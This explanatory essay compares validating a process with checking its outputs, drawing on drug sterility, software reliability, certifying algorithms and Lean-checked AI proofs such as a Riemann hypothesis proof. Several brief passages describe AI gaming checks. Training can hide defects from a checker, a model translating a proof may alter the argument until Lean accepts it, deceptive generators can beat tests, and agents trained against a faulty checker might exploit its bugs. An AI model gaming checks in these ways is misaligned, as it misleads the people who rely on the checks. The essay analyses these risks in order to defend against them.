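# Validating the process or validating the output in AI-produced work

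## What it means to assure a process or its output

People can gain confidence in a manufactured product by examining the product or by examining how its maker produces it. Medical devices offer an example of each. When a worker cuts a metal part by hand, an inspector can measure every dimension of the finished part and compare it with the drawing. Testing the strength of a sterile package's seal, however, means bursting it, which ruins the package. The manufacturer therefore bursts some packages to find which settings of temperature, pressure and time on the sealing machine give strong seals, keeps the machine within those settings, and ships the other packages without bursting them. Both examples appear in Tartal's *Process Validation Module Script*, a training talk by an official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

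AI systems now produce candidate drug molecules, computer chip layouts, working programs, and research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). In each case, people can validate the output, the process that produced it, or both. For example, a company that receives a program from an AI model can test that program, and it can also check how often the model's programs are correct and under what conditions. Most organisations do some of both, but people disagree about how much to rely on each.

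In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to evaluate whether the output of a process has a given property. An evaluation is output-focused to the extent that it examines the output, and process-focused to the extent that it examines the process. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can work through its claims, which is output-focused, or consider the reputation of the professors who wrote it and the peer review it received, which is process-focused. Carlsmith thinks most real evaluations mix the two. He is writing about alignment research, but the distinction applies more generally.

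### Terms

A generator is whatever produces the work, such as a factory line, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code), an AI model, or a model together with its tools and prompts. An artifact is one finished product of a generator. The specification states in writing the property the artifact must have, which is Carlsmith's X. A checker is the test, program, proof system or person that accepts or rejects an artifact. Output assurance is confidence in an artifact that comes from examining it, and process assurance is confidence in an artifact that comes from evidence about the generator and how it was run.

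The same object can be an artifact in one question and a generator in another. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposes evaluating the procedure that trains a model instead of the resulting model. In this case the training procedure is the generator and the model is the artifact, but the model becomes the generator when it writes code.

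Regulators also defined verification and process validation, long before they had to consider AI. GHTF's *Quality Management Systems* (2004) is guidance from the Global Harmonization Task Force, a group of medical device regulators and manufacturers. It defines verification as confirming, by examination and with objective evidence, that a thing meets its specified requirements. Process validation means establishing, also by objective evidence, that a process consistently yields products that meet requirements set in advance. The word "consistently" extends process validation to everything the process will make, while verification can concern a single part. For medicines, PIC/S's *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), which an association of medicines inspectorates brought into force in October 2026, asks for documentary evidence that a process can deliver the required quality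 repeatedly and reliably when it runs within its design parameters. It adds that manufacturers have to keep monitoring the process for as long as they make the product, because processes drift and people change them.

US device rules used to contain almost the same definitions as the GHTF guidance. A new rule replaced them on 2 February 2026 (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, 2026). It takes most of its definitions from two international standards, ISO 13485 and ISO 9000 (eCFR, *Quality Management System Regulation*, 2024).

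Neither verification nor process validation establishes whether the specification is right. If the burst pressure specified for a seal is too low, every package can pass and still leak in use. The former US rule covered this separately under design validation, the check that a design suits its intended use. Tartal gives a clinical trial as an example of the evidence for it.

The old rule, quoted in Tartal's slides *Process Validation* (2015), also required manufacturers to validate a process wherever later inspection and test could not "fully verify" its results. In the training talk, Tartal explains that full verification means being able to confirm all of a product's key quality attributes with high confidence. An inspector can measure the dimensions of an injection-moulded part, but an impact test of its strength destroys it, so the moulding process needs validation even though much of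 the part can be inspected.

Under GHTF guidance, the decision also depends on cost. The manufacturer first asks whether a later measurement can verify the output, and then whether verification alone would remove any unacceptable risk at a reasonable cost. If both answers are yes, the manufacturer verifies the output and keeps the process under control. Otherwise, the manufacturer validates the process or redesigns the product so that a simple check is enough. A manufacturer may therefore validate the process even when a good check exists, because running that check on every item would cost too much.

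### Process supervision

Machine-learning papers use the similar terms "outcome supervision" and "process supervision" in a different sense, for two ways of training a model. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts. Under outcome supervision the reward depends on the final answer, and under process supervision it depends on the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if a verifier finds the final answer correct and 0 if not, and the process reward as a sum of scores, one for each step given the steps before it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes the two by what the learner observes. The learner has the full sequence of steps and the outcome in both cases, but only process supervision also labels each step as valid or invalid.

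The best-known comparison is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which trained reward models to score candidate solutions to mathematics problems and had each model choose the best of 500 candidates. Reward models trained on step labels did clearly better than those trained on outcomes, at every quantity of training data. This is partly because a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and a check of the final answer then rewards those steps too. The paper cautions that its set of problems may exaggerate this weakness. Step labels from human experts are expensive, and later work tries to do without them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a judging model only for correctly predicting whether a solution's outcome is right, on the theory that a judge that assesses the steps well will predict the outcome better.

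All of this concerns how to train a model, or how to pick among its attempts. Process assurance is evidence that someone can cite for trusting what a generator makes. A developer could train a model on final answers alone, without process supervision, and then measure its error rate over thousands of tasks. That measurement would still be process assurance. The shared vocabulary is also confusing because step-scoring models are used after training as well. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes their role in guiding a model's reasoning while it works on a problem. In that role, a step scorer reads a particular chain of reasoning that the model has produced, so it is a checker and provides output assurance.

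### Guarantees for one artifact and guarantees on average

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average over many questions and does not guarantee that this answer is correct. If the model could also supply a formal proof, Bob could check the proof without relying on the benchmark.

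The paper defines both halves precisely. A model is α-correct if, for inputs drawn from some distribution, its answer is right with probability at least α. The other half concerns a verifier, a fixed and efficient algorithm that questions whoever supplied the answer (the prover) and then accepts or rejects. The verifier is sound if, for every input and every wrong answer, it accepts with probability at most ε, a small number called the soundness error. This must hold for every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how the verifier works. Unlike the benchmark figure α, soundness does not depend on which questions people tend to ask. A checker that is sound in the strict sense, meaning it never accepts an artifact that lacks the specified property, has an ε of zero.

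Soundness doesn't determine how often the model will produce an answer that passes. Amit and colleagues call this rate the model's verifiability, and it is again an average. If a model convinces the verifier with probability β, its answers are correct with probability at least β − ε. The verifier protects users from wrong answers but doesn't make the model produce right ones more often. A user whose answer fails can ask the model to try again or look for a better model.

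Output assurance generally gives guarantees for single artifacts and process assurance gives averages, but there are exceptions in both directions. PIC/S notes that routine quality control of medicines typically tests random samples from a batch. Those tests are evidence about the untested tablet a patient receives only because the same process made both. Similarly, the burst test examines one package directly but provides only process evidence about the next package on the line. A checker that examines every artifact but misses some defects also leaves only a probability that a given accepted artifact is sound. In the other direction, a mathematical proof that a compiler translates every program correctly is evidence about the generator, but it covers each individual translation.

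### The residual defect rate

Where neither side offers a proof, some simple arithmetic shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Let p be the share of a generator's artifacts that are defective, and let s be the share of those defects that the checker catches. Assume that the checker raises no false alarms, so that it accepts every good artifact. Out of N artifacts, pN are defective, and the checker lets p(1 − s)N of them through. It also accepts all (1 − p)N good ones. The residual defect rate, the share of accepted artifacts that are nevertheless defective, is therefore

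p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Three cases, each with 10,000 artifacts, give a feel for the numbers.

| Generator defect rate p | Share caught s | Defective artifacts accepted | Good artifacts accepted | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10 | 9,000 | about 0.11% |
| 10% | 50% | 500 | 9,000 | about 5.3% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 9,900 | about 0.5% |

Evidence about the process helps show how often the generator is wrong, while evidence about the output helps show what share of defects the checker catches. If a generator is wrong one time in ten, a checker that catches 99% of defects reduces the error rate among accepted outputs to about one in 900. A checker that catches only half leaves it at about one in 19. A buyer who has only the weaker checker can still reach about one in 200 by finding a generator that is wrong one time in 100.

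The trade is easier to see in odds. Before any check, the odds that an artifact is defective are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies those odds by 1 − s, the share of defects that the checker misses. Cutting the miss rate tenfold therefore has the same effect as cutting the generator's defect odds tenfold, and the choice between them depends on which takes fewer resources. The trade disappears at the extremes. If s is 100%, the residual rate is zero however bad the generator is, and process evidence bears only on how many artifacts the user has to throw away. If s is zero, because no check is possible or nobody runs one, the residual rate is p.

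False alarms change the result only modestly. If the checker in the second case also rejected a fifth of the good artifacts, the residual rate would rise from 5.3% to about 6.5%. Uncertainty about s is a bigger problem, because measuring s requires artifacts with known defects, and those defects may not resemble the ones that occur in use.

### When the check depends on the generator

The formula treats s as a property of the checker alone, so it assumes that the checker catches the same share of defects no matter how the generator was made and, in particular, how it was trained. Carlsmith gives examples in which a check loses strength when the source changes. An investigator may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent one. The same alibi would be weaker evidence if it came from a far more capable liar. Likewise, a manager's review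 may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose.

Carlsmith finds it hard to think of a check that is wholly independent of the source. The best candidate is factoring. If someone asks for the two prime factors of a large number, anyone can check the answers by multiplying them together, no matter who or what supplied them. Tests on a solar cell, by contrast, are adequate for a cell from an ordinary company, but it is much less clear that they would expose a faulty cell that an arbitrarily powerful AI had designed to pass them.

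Optimisation pressure, meaning training or selection that favours whatever passes the check whether or not it is correct, can lower s even if the generator has no intention to deceive. In the first row of the table, 1,000 of 10,000 artifacts are defective and the checker catches 990 of them. Suppose the developer then trains the generator against this checker until everything passes. The training may have repaired the 990, which leaves 10 defective artifacts and a residual rate of 0.1%. Or it may have replaced their defects with ones the checker cannot detect, which leaves all 1,000 defective and a residual rate of 10%. Either way, the pass rate is 100% and the checker catches none of the remaining defects, although an accurate measurement before the training put s at 99%. Telling the two cases apart requires a different check or evidence about how the training changed the generator. Only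 a sound checker avoids the problem, because whatever passes it after training still meets the specification.

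## The case for checking every output

If a checker is sound, any answer that passes it is correct, whether the answer came from a careless student, a buggy program or an AI system trained to deceive. Users therefore don't need to trust the generator or know anything about it. They can use the most capable generator available and focus on the checker, which is usually far smaller.

Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. One part of Lean helps users construct proofs, and a separate part, the kernel, checks them. When a bug in the kernel caused it to accept a false proof in July 2026, some users suggested restricting the first part so that nobody could construct such a proof. De Moura (2026) rejected the idea in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* because an attacker can skip that part and write the proof files directly,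 so the kernel has to be able to reject bad proofs on its own.

### Answers that come with certificates

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan set out the theory before current AI, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker receives a program and an input, and may also run the program on other inputs it chooses. If the program is correct on every input, the checker should accept its answer. If the answer on this input is wrong, the checker must report a bug with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes. Neither condition refers to the program's code or its author.

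One of their examples checks a program that decides whether two graphs are isomorphic. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If the program reports that graphs G and H are not isomorphic, the checker tosses a coin to pick one of them, relabels its points at random, and runs the program again to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. A correct program will return yes whenever the checker picked G and no whenever it picked H. But if G and H are in fact isomorphic, the relabelled graph doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program has a one in two chance of returning the expected answer. The chance of it doing so 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

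Certifying algorithms make answers easier to check by returning each one with a certificate, extra data that lets a simple checker confirm the answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer develop the idea in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). A standard example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that each point can be coloured red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

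A graph has four points A, B, C and D, with lines A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. A program answers that the graph is bipartite and supplies a colouring, with A and C red and B and D blue. The checker finds one red end and one blue end on each of the four lines, and accepts. With the line A–C added, the program answers that the graph is not bipartite and gives the loop A–B–C–A as its certificate. The checker confirms that the graph contains all three lines and that three is odd. This is enough, because the colours have to alternate around a loop. If A is red, B must be blue and C red, and then the line from C back to A has two red ends. The same thing happens on any loop of odd length.

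Every graph has either such a colouring or such a loop, so a correct program can always supply a certificate. The checker doesn't examine how the program found it. Without a certificate, a user told "not bipartite" has to trust the program or solve the problem again. Mehlhorn and Näher encountered this problem with their software library, LEDA. An early version of its test for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing lines, wrongly rejected a planar graph. Later versions return a drawing with every yes answer and a forbidden subgraph with every no.

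Researchers have since found certificates for many other problems. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) covers matrix calculations, and *iSMC* (2026) covers model checking, which tests whether a hardware or software design can reach a forbidden state. Compiler writers use a related method, translation validation, to compare each compiled program with its source.

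### What a verifier guarantees for one answer

Amit and colleagues apply the same theory to AI models. Their verifier's soundness protects against error on each answer separately, as in the example of Bob's algebra question. The verifier must also be complete, meaning that some honest prover can convince it of the correct answer on every input. A trained model will not match that ideal prover, so it will sometimes fail to prove a correct answer.

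Amit and colleagues trained a small model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove each result. Such a proof can be short. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, and gives the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 48 and 18, and that −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides this sum, so it cannot be larger than 6.

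The guarantee also holds when a user retries repeatedly. Suppose a verifier accepts any given wrong answer with a probability of at most one in a million, and the user makes 1,000 attempts. The chance that any wrong answer gets through is at most one in a thousand, however the model chose its attempts. Tests that miss some defects provide no such limit, because retrying until something passes is a form of optimisation pressure that can select for the defects they miss.

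In principle, this approach covers many problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, but in practice somebody has to design the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models depend on hand-crafted verifiers, and Amit and colleagues tailor each one to a single, precisely defined task. The guarantee also does not apply when a person reads an AI model's argument and decides whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies that situation and drops the usual assumption that the verifier performs every check exactly, because people make mistakes.

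### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest AI example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and at ten seconds a line, a person would need more than five years without sleep to read it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

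The communities could do this in a day because of how Lean represents proofs. In Lean, a proposition is a type, like "whole number" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an expression of that type. Lean's kernel computes the expression's type using a fixed set of rules and accepts the proof if the result matches the stated theorem. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes such an expression as a certificate. Any method may produce it, including guesswork or an AI model, and an independent checker can validate it later.

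A reader of the Riemann proof has to trust that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a Lean function needs a value everywhere.

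A reader must also trust the axioms, the assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. Someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by adding it as an axiom. Sutherland confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the Mathlib files it uses match the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definition of the zeta function.

Finally, the reader has to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it, although not any particular copy. The Lean and Mathlib communities exported the proof as inert data, which protects the checkers from any malicious code in the original files. They then ran several checkers on it, including some that third parties wrote in different programming languages. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads in Sutherland's run. Another checker, con-leche, took just over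 three minutes on 64 threads.

The reader does not have to trust Claude, Alpöge or the 17 million lines. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 only support it. If a supporting file contained a false lemma, the kernel would reject its proof. The reader also does not have to trust the first people who ran the checks, which matters because Sutherland ran them with Claude Code, a coding agent from the same company as Claude. Sutherland's page gives the files and commands for repeating the checks, and by the next day dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also reported successful checks, including one of a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

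Until recently, this kind of assurance took more work than most mathematicians could put in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The resources needed for checking are now a bigger concern. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and writes that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to projects of that size.

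### When the formal statement is wrong

A sound checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A plausible Lean version makes this claim for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

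That mistake would come to light quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the author intended is more dangerous, because Lean will still accept its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more than this, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

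Those who favour checking reply that people can read a statement even when they can't read its proof. This argument works well for the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of it more than a year before the proof existed, so they could not have tailored it to Claude's argument. They also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been badly wrong. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved this statement and not a similar one.

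The reply is weaker for theorems that need many new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena reports that about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof rules out some mistakes in the definitions but not others. If a definition left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But if a definition accidentally let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than intended and could still have a proof.

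Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise a different problem, which is that an AI model translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that no algorithm can, in general, resolve the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical prose. A theorem whose formal statement is correct still stands, because the Lean proof establishes it independently of the written argument. But the Lean check isn't evidence that the written argument works, and nobody has checked that argument separately.

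### When the checker has bugs

Proof checkers are programs, and people found several serious bugs in them in 2026. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, although the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was safe.

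In a more serious case three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple rule for changing whole numbers always leads to 1. The disproof was false, but both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. De Moura explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a definition. Nanoda checked that part but had an unrelated bug, and an expression in the false proof exploited both flaws. Nanoda's author had already fixed nanoda's bug, and Lean's developers pushed a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving a report.

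De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since the false proof needed two different bugs. They do, but they protect less against a hostile generator than against honest mistakes. If two checkers each miss one bad proof in 1,000, and their misses are independent, only one bad proof in a million will get past both. That calculation fails when a person or an AI model searches for a proof that both will accept. Kumar's file was such a proof, even if the AI model had seen the earlier report of nanoda's bug, which Kumar could not rule out.

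Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. He thinks Lean puts too much into its kernel. In systems such as HOL Light, the kernel contains only a few basic rules, and developers derive everything else from those rules outside the kernel. According to Carneiro, Lean's designers also wanted a simpler kernel, partly because complicated features had repeatedly caused soundness bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant.

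Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used a specialised AI model to search the Lean kernel for further mistakes. The model found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This is some evidence against Paulson's claim, although these bugs came from a deliberate search, not from false theorems that somebody had tried to publish.

Lean's developers have also begun to prove that their checkers are sound. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote the checker con-leche and proved that every set of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent. As de Moura points out, a bug could remain in the compiler or in the software that con-leche runs on, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into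 Rust as a second checker, con-ron, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Lean and Mathlib communities used both checkers on the Riemann proof.

This is partly circular, since Claude also helped find the Riemann proof, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a false Riemann proof would be accepted only if more than one bug had gone undetected. Con-leche would have to accept it, which would mean that con-leche's soundness proof was wrong or that its compiler or runtime had failed. The official kernel and the third-party checkers would have to accept it too. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). That is reassuring about current models, but training against a faulty checker could still produce such behaviour.

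### Correct proofs that people don't understand

A proof check establishes that a theorem is true without explaining why. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, they had full confidence in it but still looked forward to work that would help explain its ideas. A library of valid proofs could also be a poor one. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

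The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have changed their rules because of this gap. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, under their own names and in public, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. A video adds little evidence that a machine-checked theorem is true, but it helps reviewers judge whether at least one author understands the result.

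## The case for assuring the process: drug manufacturing

A proof checker can verify a whole proof without damaging it, but makers of injectable drugs cannot check their product this way. Every vial must be sterile, meaning free of living microorganisms, and a laboratory can only test a vial for this by opening it and using up the contents.

The FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987) states that quality "cannot be inspected or tested into the finished product", so designers have to build it in and the manufacturer has to control every step of production. Drug and device makers have worked from this position since. According to GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012), this view gained support after a series of contamination problems with large bottles of injectable fluid in the 1970s.

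The FDA gave examples of defects that ordinary inspection had missed. An infant warmer failed because of a bad weld that looked sound. Heart valves broke inside patients because machining had left microscopic scratches from which the metal cracked, even though every valve had met its specifications for material and dimensions. The valves support the case for better product tests as well as better control of the machining, since the FDA adds that fatigue tests of production valves under simulated use could have revealed the problem. The FDA also wrote that product testing plays a major role in almost all cases. Sterility is the clearest case in which testing the product can't be enough.

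### Why sampling cannot show that a batch is sterile

In a typical sterility test, a laboratory takes 20 units from a large batch, puts their contents into a nutrient medium and incubates it for 14 days. If nothing grows, the batch passes. Suppose 1% of the units are contaminated. Each sampled unit is clean with probability 0.99, so all 20 are clean with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates, assuming the test detects every contaminated unit in the sample.

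| Share of units contaminated | Chance that all 20 sampled units pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1 in a million | 99.998% |

Larger samples help very little. The testing company Nelson Labs calculates that if one unit in 1,000 is contaminated, doubling the sample from 20 units to 40 raises the chance of detection from 2% to 3.9%.

The US standard for products sterilised in their final containers allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a unit is non-sterile. It appears in *Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products*, a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines. To show by sampling that a process meets this standard, a manufacturer would have to test about 3 million units and find all of them sterile. A process exactly at the limit would pass that test less than 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ falls below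 0.05 when n, the number of units tested, reaches about 3 million.

If all n units in a test pass, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, defect rates above roughly 3/n. Ruling out rates above 1% therefore takes about 300 clean units, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. For very small samples the exact formula is better than this approximation. By that formula, 20 clean units rule out only contamination rates above about 14%.

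Each test also destroys the unit tested, so after 3 million tests the manufacturer could sell none of those units. The results would be evidence about the process that made the remaining units, and that evidence would be incomplete because some microorganisms don't grow in the prescribed media. USP's chapter on the test, *Sterility Tests*, states that these procedures are not designed to ensure that a batch is sterile, and that manufacturers ensure sterility mainly by validating the sterilisation process.

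### Calculating how many organisms survive

Manufacturers reach the figure of one in a million by calculation. At a steady temperature, steam kills roughly the same fraction of a microbial population in every minute. The D value is the time it takes to kill 90%. If a vial starts with N₀ organisms, the expected number alive after t minutes is

N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

If a vial holds 100 organisms and the D value is one minute, on average 10 organisms are alive after one minute, one after two minutes and 0.1 after three. After 8 minutes the expected number is one in a million. An expected number this small is almost equal to the probability that anything survived, so about one vial in a million would be non-sterile.

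Nobody observes that one vial. The end of the curve is extrapolated from experiments on the earlier part, where survivors are easy to count. Laboratories use biological indicators, which carry about a million spores of a species known to resist the treatment. With a D value of one minute, an indicator should have about 100,000 living spores after one minute and 1,000 after three. If the counts match this pattern across several indicators and exposure times, the manufacturer has good evidence for the kill rate without testing millions of vials.

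The calculation depends on its inputs. Suppose the vials contain a hardier organism with a D value of two minutes. Eight minutes of heat then reduce 100 organisms to 0.01 per vial, so about one vial in 100 is non-sterile. That is 10,000 times the intended rate, yet a 20-unit sterility test would still pass about 82% of such batches. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018), part of the EU's rules for drug manufacturing, therefore calls for a count of the microorganisms in each batch before sterilisation. The manufacturer also has to identify any it finds, to confirm that they don't form spores, which can be more resistant.

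Manufacturers can also add a margin by using an "overkill" process if the product tolerates heat well. USP generally defines this as the equivalent of at least 12 minutes at about 121°C. In the example with the hardier organism, 12 minutes would cut the non-sterile share from one in 100 to one in 10,000. That is still above one in a million, so even a generous margin doesn't make it safe to ignore what is in the vials.

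Manufacturers can rely heavily on process evidence here because they have a causal model, confirmed by experiments, that predicts how changes in time or temperature affect microorganisms. They can apply the model to an untested vial if they know how hot the vial became, for how long, and roughly what was in it.

Some drugs can't withstand sterilisation in their final containers, so manufacturers sterilise the components separately and assemble them in a very clean environment, a method called aseptic processing. No later step kills organisms that get in during assembly, so manufacturers can't calculate a minimum level of sterility from a kill rate. They estimate the risk in other ways, for example by filling containers with nutrient medium instead of the drug and counting how many show growth, which has the same limits as other sampling.

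### Releasing batches without a sterility test

A manufacturer whose process supports this calculation can ask its regulator for permission to drop the sterility test. Under parametric release, the manufacturer ships a batch if the records show that time, temperature and the other critical parameters stayed within their validated limits. Since 1985, the FDA has accepted this for drugs sterilised by moist heat, according to its *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010). EU rules also allow it for dry heat and ionising radiation, but only for products sterilised in their final containers.

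The manufacturer still has to check some things on every load. The FDA requires a load monitor, which is a physical, chemical or biological indicator that goes through the steriliser with the product. This guards against the product never having been in the steriliser, which a perfect temperature record would not reveal. In the EU, two independent systems have to check the sterilisation record against the specification. They can be two people, or a validated computer system and a person.

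Under both FDA and European Commission rules, passing a sterility test does not justify releasing a batch if a critical parameter fell outside its limits. The rules give a temperature record priority over a direct test of the drug. A batch with one contaminated unit in 100 will usually pass that test, so a pass is weak evidence that an inadequate heat treatment sterilized the drug.

PIC/S's *Guidance on Parametric Release* (2001) still gives the sterility test a role before approval. A completely new product is unlikely to qualify, because inspectors want to see a period of satisfactory test results first. If a manufacturer tested 20 units from each of 100 batches and found no growth, those 2,000 results would rule out contamination rates above about 0.15%. They would also check the causal model to some extent, since a serious mistake in it would probably have shown up, but the 0.15% limit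 is 1,500 times weaker than the claim the manufacturer wants to make.

The same guidance mentions an opposing view, that the sterility test is the last chance to detect a failure and nobody should give it up lightly. Laboratory staff also handle each unit during the test and have sometimes noticed faults, such as leaks, that other tests missed. Where that has happened, PIC/S wants additional testing in place before inspectors approve parametric release. The objection is strongest for failures outside the causal model, such as a badly sealed container that lets microorganisms in after a perfect heat cycle. Even then, a sample of 20 will probably find the fault only if it affects many units.

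Regulators have mostly settled on using several kinds of evidence. Health Canada's *Annex 1 to the Good manufacturing practices guide* (2024) tells manufacturers not to rely solely on any final sterilisation process or any finished product test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025) does not let manufacturers of veterinary medicines demonstrate sterility by end testing alone, but it accepts parametric release under certain conditions. In *Parametric Release of Moist Heat Sterilized Products*, Sadowski and Langille (2022) call for more manufacturers to adopt parametric release. Their example of relying too heavily on tests is a case in which people used test results to decide what to do with anthrax spores after irradiation.

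### Why sampling cannot show that software almost never fails

Software has no equivalent of the D value. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined the consequences in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

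Developers usually fix bugs as they find them, and they could extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with published data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would be rarer than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

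Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority answer. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. But people who solve the same problem tend to find the same parts hard, so their errors may not be independent. Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent errors would produce.

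A test long enough to confirm independence at these rates is also impractical. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a more than 90% chance of showing no joint failure, and the developers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

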